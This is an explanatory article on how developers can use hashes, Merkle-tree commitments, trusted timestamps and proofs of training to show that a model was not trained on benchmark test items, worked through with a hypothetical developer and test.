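# Cryptographic commitments and proofs about which data trained a model

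## What has to be proved to rule out a test item

Cryptographic commitments and proofs about training data let the developer of an AI model give outsiders evidence of what the model was trained on. Developers can use them to defend benchmark scores. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare models. Each question or task, together with its answer, is a benchmark item. The score is meant to measure how well a model handles problems it has not seen before, but it no longer does so when the training data contains the items or close copies of them. Researchers call this contamination.

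Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how contamination affects scores. They trained small language models, of 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with zero to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition mathematics problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as well as clean models, which were trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the ceiling. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, scores fell back to the level of clean models. The contaminated models had memorized the solutions and learned almost no mathematics. A hundred copies is a lot, but larger models gained more than smaller ones from the same number of copies.

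The problem also affects models in wide use. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audits a benchmark of 500 programming tasks drawn from public code. OpenAI used one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. Each of the three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI compared this to showing students the exam beforehand, and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

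When a developer publishes its corpus, meaning all the data it declares as used in training, anyone can search it for test items. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search tool for very large text collections, reports that 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, count as contaminated in the public web corpus DCLM-baseline. Most released models have no public corpus. The developer may say, and believe, that it filtered out the test, but filters have bugs and outsiders have no files to check.

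Suppose a group of mathematicians publishes a test of 1,000 problems in March. In June, a developer called Fernhill releases a model, reports that it solves 910 of them, and says that the model never trained on the test. A verifier, someone who wants to check that claim without trusting Fernhill, can only query the finished model.

### What the finished model can show

Questioning the model can prove that Fernhill's statement is false. Suppose the mathematicians had printed a random nine-digit number beside each problem. If the model gives problem 412's number a higher probability than any of the other 999,999,999 possibilities, it has almost certainly seen that page. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule. If someone draws a marker at random from N possibilities, and the model is independent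 of the draw, the marker will be among the model's top k guesses with probability at most k/N. The nine-digit number would therefore rank first with probability at most one in a billion. This calculation can be done without knowing what is in the corpus. Hidden watermarks can support a similar argument, as can long passages that the model recites word for word.

No comparable test can show that a model was not trained on an item. If the true number does not rank unusually high, Fernhill may have removed the numbers and kept the problems, or the model may have seen the page once and retained too little for the test to detect. One good trace is enough to show that an item was used, but ruling it out requires proving that it appeared in no document at any point in training, and training without the item leaves no trace for a verifier to find.

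Statistical tests run into this limit quickly. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the most careful. The items in most benchmarks have no natural order, so a clean model should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one, while a model that memorised the file will assign it a higher probability. Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text into which they had inserted ten test sets, most of around 1,000 items, the size of the mathematicians' test. They detected every set that appeared ten times or more. Their conference slides give a detection rate of about half for sets that appeared two to four times. The three sets that appeared once gave p-values of 0.156, 0.462 and 0.478, none of them significant, so Fernhill could include the whole test in its training data once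 and expect to pass.

Oren and colleagues say that a non-significant result is not direct evidence that a model is uncontaminated, and that their method covers only verbatim copies of the test. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, adds that the method misses items that appear in the training data one at a time or in another format.

Other tests check single items. This is usually called membership inference, and it typically looks for text to which a model assigns unusually high probability. The right comparison is with the same model trained without the item, which no outsider can train. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such tests cannot bound their false-alarm rate. Missed cases are just as much of a problem here. Braun looked for contamination in models' internal activations and found one apparently significant result, at p = 0.0075, which rose to p = 0.0745 after accounting for uncertainty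 in the correction used. Models that researchers had deliberately contaminated also came out as clean. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that contamination could raise a reasoning model's scores by about nine points on average, while developers could make most detection methods perform little better than chance.

So a positive result from one of these tests may deserve attention, depending on the test. The verifier would get a negative result from a clean model, but quite possibly also from one trained on all thousand problems.

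### How training turns data into weights

A verifier who cannot settle the matter from the finished model has to look at how Fernhill made it. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time. In each training step the program takes a batch, a small group of examples from the corpus, and computes a gradient for each example: the direction in which changing the weights would most increase the model's error on it. The program averages the gradients and moves the weights a short distance the other way. In its simplest form,

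new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b) / b

where g₁ to g_b are the gradients of the b examples in the batch and η sets the size of the move. Most large training programs also keep an optimizer state, a set of running averages of past gradients that shapes the next move. To repeat a step, a verifier therefore needs the old weights, the optimizer state, the batch and the settings. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals, partly so that they can resume after a crash, and these copies are checkpoints.

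Two batches with different examples can have almost the same average gradient, and so lead to almost the same new weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) concluded in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a developer can therefore reach the same weights from a dataset that contains an item and from one that does not. This means that examining the weights cannot establish whether the item was used. They showed that even a full series of checkpoints does not formally prove that an item was left out. A developer can instead hope to prove that it followed a particular procedure designed for outsiders to audit.

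*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof-of-training-data as any protocol that convinces a verifier which data produced given weights. The developer hands over a training record containing the data order, settings and checkpoints, and this record must meet two conditions. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that did not come from the declared training. Uniqueness means that the developer cannot find a second dataset from which honest training would produce the same weights. If both conditions hold, the developer can prove that a test item was absent by giving a complete account of the training data, which the verifier can then search for the item.

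### The tools for proving it

Fernhill will not want to publish its corpus, but cryptography would let it make checkable statements about the data while keeping it secret. The simplest tool is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one comma in the file gives an entirely different hash, and finding two files with the same hash is infeasible. A commitment is a published value that fixes some data without revealing it. It has to be binding, so that Fernhill cannot later pass off different data as the data it committed to, and hiding, so that nobody can read the data from it. A hash alone is binding but not always hiding, because anyone who can guess a short document can hash the guess and compare. Mixing a secret random number into the data before hashing prevents this. For a corpus of many documents, a developer can publish a Merkle root, a single hash that commits to the whole list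 and allows short proofs about its entries.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Fernhill might use one to show that a committed corpus lacks problem 412 without revealing the corpus. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe the broader family of techniques as a way to settle whether an output came from running a stated program on a stated input. Checking such a proof usually takes far less computation than rerunning the program. Allen and colleagues also warn that people in the cryptocurrency business often call proofs "zero-knowledge" when they are merely short and may hide nothing.

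Soundness means that a false claim passes only with a small, stated probability, and completeness means that an honest developer passes. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) prove a limit on the chance that a record with k or more false training steps survives checking. The limit depends on how much computing the parties use for the checks. A soundness figure applies only to the exact claim proved. For example, a proof that the committed corpus lacks the test, even with a one-in-a-billion error rate, does not show whether Fernhill used that corpus.

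### Five links in one denial

"Our model never trained on this test" contains five claims, and a gap at any one of them leaves room for the thousand problems.

1. Fernhill fixed the corpus. Without a binding commitment, "the corpus" is whatever files Fernhill produces on the day. When a verifier asks about problem 412, Fernhill can delete it and then answer truthfully about what remains.

2. It did so by a known date. Suppose the commitment dates from June, after Fernhill had trained the model and read the test. Fernhill could have assembled a corpus to fit weights it already had. Or it could have written ten thousand lookalike problems before training, none of them close enough to the originals for a search to flag. A commitment from January, two months before the mathematicians published, closes off both, provided that training began after it and nobody leaked the test.

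3. The corpus contains no benchmark item. An early date does not settle this, because people who write tests borrow from older material. If 200 of the problems came from a competition website, a crawl made in January may well include them, and the commitment looks the same either way. The developer and the verifier also have to agree on what counts as a copy. As Braun notes, earlier work found that paraphrased items slip past searches for overlapping text and still inflate scores.

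4. The released weights came from that corpus. Fernhill can commit in January to a spotless collection of textbooks and then train on something else. Everything it proves about the textbooks will be true, and the model will have nothing to do with them.

5. Nothing else entered training. Here Fernhill does train on the whole committed corpus, and slips in the test as well. It could use an extra batch, or a last round of tuning after the main run, or starting weights from an older model that had already seen the problems.

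The extra batch need not be large. The MATH test set contains about 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 280 per problem, so the mathematicians' thousand problems would take up about 280,000. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, in 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each, so all thousand problems would have fitted into little more than half of one step.

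### How a developer could cheat

Choi and colleagues assume that a developer will lie only if it expects to get away with it. The crudest lie would be for Fernhill to declare training data it did not use. It would also need a matching training record, which is easy to invent if the verifier sets no rules for how training must start. For example, Fernhill could claim that its randomly chosen starting weights happened to be identical to the final ones.

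An undeclared addition is harder to spot, since most of what Fernhill says is true. A verifier can test whether the model learned the declared data, but this doesn't show whether Fernhill also used other data. If the concern is a benchmark, the verifier knows which problems to look for, but not how they were worded in training. Fernhill can also skip some declared documents to make room for the benchmark problems. The amount of data then matches the declaration, and so, roughly, does the distance the weights moved, which might otherwise have revealed the addition.

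A developer might also falsely claim to have removed data. Fernhill might find 200 of the problems in its corpus, announce that it has removed them and retrained, and then release the old weights. Privacy researchers are familiar with this situation because people can ask a company to delete their data from a model. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) produced substitute training logs for small image models that let the owner deny having used almost any chosen picture. However, *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that existing forgeries often leave errors far larger than the normal noise from rerunning a training step.

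*zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs of removal meant to resist such forgery. The developer must use public randomness to choose the batches, so it cannot pick convenient ones. It must also prove how similarly the remaining examples and the removed one affect the weights, and the scheme flags near-duplicates as suspicious. This check would matter if Fernhill had deleted problem 412 but left a reworded copy elsewhere in the corpus.

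## Committing to a training corpus with hashes

Fernhill can fix its corpus by publishing a Merkle root, a number of 32 bytes, before training starts.

### Building the tree

Fernhill first chooses a unit of data. Suppose it picks the document, such as a web page. It writes every document in one standard form and runs it through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns input of any length into 32 bytes. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this on the results until a single hash remains. With four documents, and ‖ meaning "joined end to end":

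h₁ = H(d₁), h₂ = H(d₂), h₃ = H(d₃), h₄ = H(d₄)

a = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), b = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(a ‖ b)

To prove that d₃ belongs to the corpus, Fernhill gives the verifier d₃, h₄ and a. The verifier hashes d₃, combines the result with h₄ to get b, combines a with b, and compares the outcome with the published root. To substitute another document for d₃, Fernhill would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

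The proofs stay short because every level halves the number of hashes. Ten billion documents is between 2³³ and 2³⁴, so the tree has 34 levels above the documents' own hashes. A proof for one document takes 34 hashes of 32 bytes, or about 1.1 kilobytes. Doubling the corpus adds 32 bytes to the proof. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for valuing training data, relies on the same property to show that a document belongs to a dataset without handing over the rest.

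Fernhill itself has to store more. The document hashes alone fill 320 gigabytes, and the whole tree about twice that. In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, a proposal from Germany's federal office for information security, Berghoff (2020) points out that joining hashes in groups of four cuts the number of intermediate hashes by up to a factor of three. The proofs get longer, though, with three neighbouring hashes at each of 17 levels, or about 1.6 kilobytes in total.

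### How long the hashing takes

The training corpus for a large model can run to tens of terabytes. According to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang's *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations on 16,384 H100 chips and cost $60 million to $120 million. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that means about 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 62 terabytes at four bytes of text per token.

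One processor core that hashes a gigabyte per second would take about 17 hours to hash the corpus, which costs roughly a dollar at five cents an hour. Building the upper levels of a tree over ten billion documents adds about one percent. With 64 cores, the job takes 16 minutes if the disks can supply data fast enough, which they probably can't. Reading the corpus at ten gigabytes per second takes an hour and three quarters. By comparison, training takes about 67 days if each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second.

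Many hash functions work through a file from beginning to end on one core, which is slow for very large files. BLAKE3, a newer hash function, splits its input into pieces and builds a Merkle tree internally, so many cores can share the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for auditing fine-tuning that uses a similar method on GPUs. The system hashes fixed-size chunks in parallel, then joins the results and hashes them.

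### One standard form

Two texts can look identical on screen and still give different hashes. An accented letter may be stored as one character or two, and Windows and Unix mark the end of a line differently. Fernhill therefore has to publish its rules for turning text into bytes, including the order of the fields in each record. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training done by an outside provider, computes its Merkle roots from data in one agreed byte format.

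The commitment should cover the exact bytes, with a separate, looser index for searching. Dropping capitals and punctuation before hashing would give near-copies the same hash, but "x = −3" and "x = 3" might also share a hash, and Fernhill could later show whichever suited it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) counts the exactness of hashing as a key drawback, since reworded copies no longer match.

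Fernhill also has to keep the files, because the content at a web address can change or disappear. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) compared an original 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, with a 2023 download from the same addresses. 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Resizing or re-encoding an image is enough to break the match. A developer that had committed to the 2018 images and kept only the addresses could have opened about a third of its commitment.

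### What the choice of unit decides

The simplest way to commit to a corpus is to hash each file. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, offers training data for its Pythia language models on its *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled* page, in roughly 20 files of 30 gigabytes each. A list of about 20 hashes would commit to all of it. With an ordinary hash, though, proving that a file contains a single page of text means handing over the whole 30-gigabyte file.

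Committing to documents gives short proofs and suits questions about sources and licences. But the model isn't trained on the raw documents. Fernhill filters out junk, removes duplicates, repeats some sources and thins out others, then converts the text to tokens and cuts the stream into sequences of equal length. A root over the raw documents leaves all of these steps unproved. A filter might have removed problem 412 from the raw crawl, or the problem might have been absent from the crawl and added later, when another model rewrote web pages as exercises. A verifier can recheck a filter on a few hundred sampled documents if the filter treats each document separately. Sampling is little help in checking deduplication, which compares each document with all the others.

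A root over the batches, in training order, more closely reflects what the model was trained on. For the 18,000 batches in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, the tree needs 15 levels and a proof takes 480 bytes. The verifier needs a whole batch of 491,520 tokens to check a proof, unless the developer also builds a small tree over the sequences in each batch. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, this adds nine hashes to the proof. Problem 412 may still be split between two sequences.

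Batches alone don't record where their text came from, and a document used in four passes through the data gets hashed four times. Berghoff's design avoids both problems by keeping two lists under one root. The first gives every training item a number and a hash, and the second gives the numbers in the order training used them. The same root covers the settings, random seeds and starting weights. In *OVIG*, the model owner publishes the dataset's root with the batch size and preprocessing rules, so both sides can work out the batch schedule before training begins. Some defences against forgery go further and derive the training seed from the data hash.

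All of this assumes that the developer knows its batches in advance. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests committing to them at the start, but says there is no obvious way to do this for online reinforcement learning, which generates its data during training. Liu and Sharma hash each batch when training reaches it, so their record can cover data generated during the run but can't show that the developer had fixed the data beforehand.

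### Adding a manifest

A root over text alone does not tie a document to its source. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, put that information inside the tree. They hash each training example together with its label, its source, its licence and a hash describing its preprocessing. A separate manifest lists the sources and licences, hashes of the preprocessing code, the rules for which data qualifies, the method for drawing batches and the training settings. Before training, a registry or other third party can record three hashes: one for the corpus, one for the manifest and one for the starting weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues likewise combine the model's design, its dataset and its starting weights:

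published hash = H(H(design) ‖ MerkleRoot(dataset) ‖ MerkleRoot(starting weights))

Akgül and colleagues also let the manifest set quotas. They sort the examples into bins, such as languages or types of source, and limit how many from each bin training may use in one pass through the data. In their notation,

Σ M eₜ ≤ γ

where eₜ marks the examples in batch t, M assigns each example to its bins, and γ lists the limits. The sum runs over all batches in the pass. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the totals stay within the limits without revealing which examples the developer drew. In their fine-tuning experiments they report no quota violations.

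Fernhill could set a limit of zero for a bin called "benchmark items". The proof would then show that training used no example with that label. But Fernhill writes the labels, so it could file problem 412 under "textbook exercises" and the totals would still add up. The manifest would then contain a specific false statement by Fernhill, which an auditor who sees the document could catch.

### Salting

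Fernhill must also decide how much of the tree to publish. Someone with a single web page would need the 34 neighbouring hashes as well as the root to test it. If Fernhill publishes the document hashes too, anyone can hash a page and look for it in the list. The mathematicians could check all thousand problems in seconds. A newspaper preparing a copyright claim or a competitor curious about Fernhill's sources could search the list the same way.

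Someone can recover a short, guessable page from its hash without having a copy. If the page consists of a known template and a ten-digit phone number, one core testing a million guesses per second can try every possible number in under three hours. Even a proof for one document leaks information about the document next to it, because the proof includes that document's hash.

Mixing in a secret random number, or salt, stops such tests. Every document needs its own salt, because revealing a shared one to open one document would expose all the others. Fernhill can generate the salts from a single secret key and store only that key. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) proposes that a developer post a sorted list of commitments, one per training example. The scheme needs commitments that hide the data. The paper suggests that public hashes would do in practice, but hashes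 of text that anyone can download would have to be salted.

But with salts, the mathematicians can no longer check anything without Fernhill's help. If problem 412 is in the corpus, Fernhill can prove it by revealing the document, its salt and its 34 hashes. If Fernhill chooses not to, the mathematicians can't tell from the published list whether the problem is there. To show that the problem is absent, Fernhill would need an exclusion proof. It could instead give the salts to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

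*StarCoder* (2023), which presents a model for writing code, describes a public tool for checking whether a 50-character string occurs in the training data. The tool uses a Bloom filter, a long row of bits in which each stored string switches on a few positions. If any of a string's positions is off, the string was not stored. If all are on, it probably was, though other strings may have switched them on. The filter takes up 26 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the data. *Data Portraits* (2023), which developed the method, calls on everyone who releases a dataset or model to publish something similar. Such a filter is easy to query, but users still have to trust that its makers put in all the data.

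Liu and Sharma record a secure hash of each batch to commit to the data, along with a fast hash of every short run of tokens (32 in their sample code) so that known text can be looked up. The fast hash treats the tokens as digits of a large number and keeps the remainder after division by a prime, so computing it for the next run, one token along, takes very little work. Their public leaderboard compares these hashes with known corpora and shows which corpus each match came from and how much of the text it could identify. Submitting a run therefore reveals a developer's use of well-known corpora, but text that the leaderboard doesn't have on file stays unidentified.

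### Hashes that developers have published

Several public datasets already come with hashes, mostly to protect the people who download them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* surveyed image datasets distributed as web addresses and found that only two, the face photograph collections PubFig and FaceScrub, had hashes of the images. LAION-5B had hashes of only the addresses and captions, so someone could replace an image without changing the hashes. After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M and four LAION datasets released SHA-256 hashes of the image contents.

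Few people used the older hashes. Among the six most popular download scripts for each face dataset, the researchers found only one per dataset that could check the hashes. EleutherAI's Pythia files have hashes mainly because the hosting site stores them with Git LFS, a system that identifies each large file by its SHA-256 hash. None of these datasets is secret, and the hashes do not connect them to any particular training run.

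### What a root leaves open

A root determines which data Fernhill must show when it opens the commitment, unless Fernhill has published several roots and can choose among them later. It does not prove that Fernhill trained on that data. The committed data can differ from the training data even when nobody intends to deceive, as happened with one of the Pythia models.

EleutherAI released some Pythia models trained on the standard version of a corpus called the Pile and others trained on a version with duplicates removed. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped used the version without duplicates. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Their test relies on language models assigning slightly higher probabilities to text they trained on more recently. If a model trained on a corpus in a given order,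 these probabilities should rise slightly along that order. The results strongly suggested that the model had instead trained on the standard Pile (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes an independent check. Its author restarted training from the published starting weights, once on the standard Pile and once on the deduplicated version, and measured how far the results lay from EleutherAI's own checkpoints. In the closest reproduction, the distance was 2.36 for the standard Pile and 2.63 for the deduplicated one. The gap was small, but the standard Pile came closer in every setup that tried both versions. A smaller Pythia model whose training data nobody had doubted came out closer to the deduplicated version, consistent with its documentation. The author called the evidence "convincing but not conclusive".

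If EleutherAI had published a root over the deduplicated files, it would have matched the documentation and opened correctly, but it would probably have covered the wrong data. A root also would not show that the declared data was complete or clean. Berghoff warns that his scheme protects the record of which data went into training, and that finding harmful items is a separate task.

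## Dating a commitment

Fernhill's root fixes the corpus but doesn't show when the root was made. Fernhill can write "12 January" beside it and sign the line, but it could do the same in June. NIST's *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* (2008), a draft from the US standards agency, warns that a signing time inside a signed message gives no assurance unless readers can trust the source of the time. To show that the root existed on 12 January, Fernhill needs an outside record of it made that day.

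### Getting a date from outside

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, began with a service that keeps a dated copy of every document it receives. Clients would have to hand over their documents, and the service could lie about a date to help a client. Sending only a hash solves the first problem. To solve the second, Haber and Stornetta linked the certificates. When client n sends a hash yₙ, the service returns a signed certificate:

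Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ, Lₙ), where Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

Here tₙ is the time, idₙ identifies the client, and Lₙ contains the previous client's details and a hash of the previous link. Once the next request arrives, the service tells client n who made it. A verifier who doubts Fernhill's date can ask that next client for its certificate, which must contain Fernhill's root, and then continue along the chain. To back-date the root, the service would have to get it into certificates that unrelated clients already hold. However, the service could still invent a chain of clients so long that the verifier gives up checking it.

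Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, made timestamps harder to forge by combining many clients' hashes in a Merkle tree and printing the root in a newspaper. A forger would have to alter the copies in every library. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). The article shows Haber in 2018 with the current hash circled in the New York Times.

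Trusting the service is simpler. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually known as RFC 3161, sets out the standard for this. Fernhill sends a time-stamping authority its hash and the name of the hash function. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it as a token. It never sees the corpus, and the standard forbids it to name the client in the token. The verifier has to trust that the authority's clock is right and that its private key is safe. Anyone who steals the key can sign tokens with false dates, which casts doubt on the genuine ones too. Adams and colleagues suggest getting a second token from a different authority, so that a forger would have to compromise both.

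OpenTimestamps, a free service from the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, dates commitments without relying on an authority. Bitcoin is a public ledger, copied on many computers, that grows one block of transactions at a time. The service combines Fernhill's root with other people's hashes in a Merkle tree and puts the top hash into a Bitcoin transaction. Each block has a short header containing the time and a Merkle root of the block's transactions. Fernhill gets back a list of hashing steps that leads from its root to that header, and anyone with a copy of the ledger can repeat them. The service cannot fake a date, though it could go offline before Fernhill has downloaded the full list. The verifier has to trust that no group controls enough of the network to rewrite old blocks.

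The block times are approximate. According to the Bitcoin Wiki's *Block timestamp*, a valid time must be later than the median of the previous 11 blocks and less than two hours ahead of the network's clock. Todd expects the error to stay within two or three hours, and almost certainly within a day. That is accurate enough for Fernhill, which needs to show a gap of weeks. The method also works for large collections. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd stamped all 750 million of the archive's files this way.

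Fernhill could also use a transparency log, a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot remove or change them undetected. The Sigstore project runs one for software signatures, called Rekor. Fernhill would submit its root with a signature and public key, and get back a proof that the log contains the entry. The verifier relies on outsiders to watch the log for tampering. Rekor's timestamps are less reliable than its entries. Sigstore's *Timestamps* explains that version 1 takes the time from its own internal clock and stores it outside the append-only structure, so someone could change it undetected. Version 2 leaves the time to a separate RFC 3161 authority, but Sigstore is keeping its public log on version 1 by default for the foreseeable future. Fernhill should therefore also get a timestamp token from an authority. The same tools already work for model weights, and Sigstore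 lists model signing in NVIDIA's NGC catalogue, in use since July 2025, as one of its deployments.

Hash functions and keys weaken over the years, so Fernhill may need to renew its timestamp before the old method fails. Bayer and colleagues showed that the client must stamp the document and the old certificate together. Haber and Stornetta had proposed stamping only the certificate again, but once someone can find two files with the same hash, the certificate could refer to either one. Fernhill would therefore have to hash the whole corpus again with a newer function, which is another reason to keep every file.

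### Showing that a record is recent

A timestamp shows that data existed by a certain date. To show that a record is no older than a certain date, its maker has to include something that nobody could have predicted before then. *Efficient Broadcast Time-Stamping* (Benaloh and de Mare, 1992) illustrates this with photographs of hostages. A photograph of a hostage holding today's newspaper can't be from last week, whereas holding an old document such as the Magna Carta wouldn't show that the photograph itself was old.

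A public random value can show that a record was made after the value was released, as a newspaper does in a photograph. NIST runs a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. It numbers, dates and signs each value, and includes a hash of the previous one. But Fernhill could attach this morning's value to last year's corpus. Todd points out in *Timestamping* that a beacon can date a signature but not the signed data. To date a record, the value has to affect how the record is made. A mailing-list discussion, *Best internet crypto clock*, gives the example of an experiment that takes its random inputs from the noon beacon. If the experimenter timestamps the results at one o'clock, the experiment must have run within that hour.

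A training run can work the same way. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, the developer publicly posts commitments to its data and only then uses timestamped public random bits to set the order of the examples. Suppose Fernhill posts its commitments on 12 January and sets the order with random bits published on 14 January. Training in that order can't have started before the 14th, when the data was already committed, so Fernhill can't have chosen the data to fit finished weights. The verifier still needs proof that Fernhill used that order.

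### The argument from priority

Fernhill can't compute its root until it has all the documents. If the root existed on 12 January, so did everything in the corpus, and a problem that nobody wrote until March can't be in it. Nobody has to open or search the corpus to establish this. Paraphrases and translations of the problem, which a search might miss, can't be in it either, because nobody could have made them before the original existed.

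Only the order of events matters. If the mathematicians see Fernhill's root before they write their first problem, they don't need a timestamp. The timestamp is for convincing everyone else that the root came first.

Researchers already use a weaker version of this argument, based on training cutoffs, the dates when developers say their training data ends. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination of 6 and 12 February 2025 and notes that they can reduce the risk of contamination for models with earlier cutoffs. *SGAnalog* (2026), a benchmark of circuit designs from public code repositories, compares the date of each design with the cutoffs that developers report. It has no designs from after Claude Opus 5's reported cutoff. These cutoffs are developers' own claims, and a timestamped root could support such a claim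 once someone had tied the root to the model.

### Dating the weights instead

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) relies on the date of the model rather than the date of its data. It tests models on new mathematics competitions soon after the problems come out, and its leaderboard flags any model released after the competition. If the weights existed before anyone wrote a problem, the model can't have been trained on it. Showing this requires no training record or proof of training. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so one core hashing a gigabyte per second could commit to the weights in under 14 minutes.

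The verifier has to know that the committed model is the one taking the test. If Fernhill releases the weights, anyone can hash them and compare the result with the commitment. If it offers the model only through a website, it could swap in another. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to commit to the model and then give zero-knowledge proofs that its answers came from the committed weights. Fernhill should also commit to any instructions it adds to the questions, since these could contain solutions, and it should switch off web search. *SGAnalog* gives models no tools in its baseline tests, so they can't look anything up.

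The commitment must come before the developer sees the test data. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an auditor picks the data only after the developer has committed to its weights. In the workflow that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes, the developer sees the audit data first, so its commitment prevents it from swapping the weights later but does not prevent contamination.

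A dated corpus is weaker evidence on its own because the verifier still needs proof that the weights came from it and nothing else. Liu and Sharma try to supply that proof with their training records. But Fernhill can date the corpus before training starts, and the final weights only when it ends, about 67 days later for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. For a test written in those weeks, only the corpus date is early enough. The corpus date would also cover any later model that Fernhill trained on the same corpus alone, whereas each new set of weights needs its own date and a test written after it.

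### Two timelines for Fernhill

In the first timeline, the argument succeeds:

- 12 January: Fernhill timestamps the root of its corpus.
- 14 January: Training starts.
- 20 February: Fernhill finishes all training, timestamps a hash of the weights, instructions and settings, and publishes the hash under its own name.
- 2 March: The mathematicians start writing their problems, taking the numbers in each one from that day's noon beacon value.
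- 27 March: They publish the test.
- 9 June: Fernhill releases the weights, instructions and settings and reports its score of 910. The mathematicians hash the files and get the value from February.

The weights can't have been trained on the test. The January timestamp is unnecessary here, though it would have mattered if training had run into March. The beacon shows that nobody had these exact versions of the problems before 2 March, whereas the publication date shows only that they existed by 27 March. Someone could still have leaked an early draft with different numbers, but that would probably have helped less, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that their contaminated models lost their advantage when the numbers changed.

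In the second timeline, the argument fails:

- October: The mathematicians draft their problems, adapting 200 of them from a competition website, and send the drafts to a dozen reviewers. One reviewer puts them in a public folder.
- 12 January: Fernhill timestamps the root of its corpus, which includes a recent crawl of both the website and the folder.
- 27 March: The mathematicians publish the test.
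- April: Fernhill trains the model further on exercises from a supplier.
- 3 June: Fernhill timestamps the final weights.
- 9 June: It releases the model, reports 910 and points to its January timestamp.

The January date is genuine, but the corpus already contained the drafts. Fernhill may not know this, and the mathematicians may not know about the folder. Even without the leak, the 200 adapted problems would have been in the crawl in their original form. Balunovic and colleagues reduce this risk by relying on competition organisers to check that problems are original. *SGAnalog* warns of a similar problem with its dates, since an earlier version of a circuit may have been online before the one it uses.

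The April exercises are a separate problem because the test was public by then and the supplier could have copied from it. The January root does not cover this data, and the weights were not timestamped until June. If Fernhill had also timestamped the weights in February, the extra training would have shown up as a different hash in June.

### Many commitments, only one revealed

Todd gives the example of two colleagues who disagree about what one of them said in an online chat a year ago. If either had foreseen the dispute, they could have timestamped two conflicting logs and later produced whichever suited them. Fernhill could do the same with its commitments at almost no cost, and because RFC 3161 tokens don't name the client, outsiders can't tell how many it has made.

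In January, Fernhill could timestamp two corpora, one that includes the competition website and one that doesn't, then train on the one that includes it and reveal the other. A sound proof of training would expose this, because the weights would not match the revealed corpus.

Genuine commitments to a model's weights don't prevent a misleading test result. Fernhill could timestamp 50 versions of its model in February, test them all in April and release the best. If each version would solve 890 of the 1,000 problems on average, and their luck were independent, the best of the 50 would solve about 912. The real gain would be smaller because versions of one model share much of their luck. None of the versions trained on the test, but Balunovic and colleagues also count choosing a model by its benchmark score as a form of contamination.

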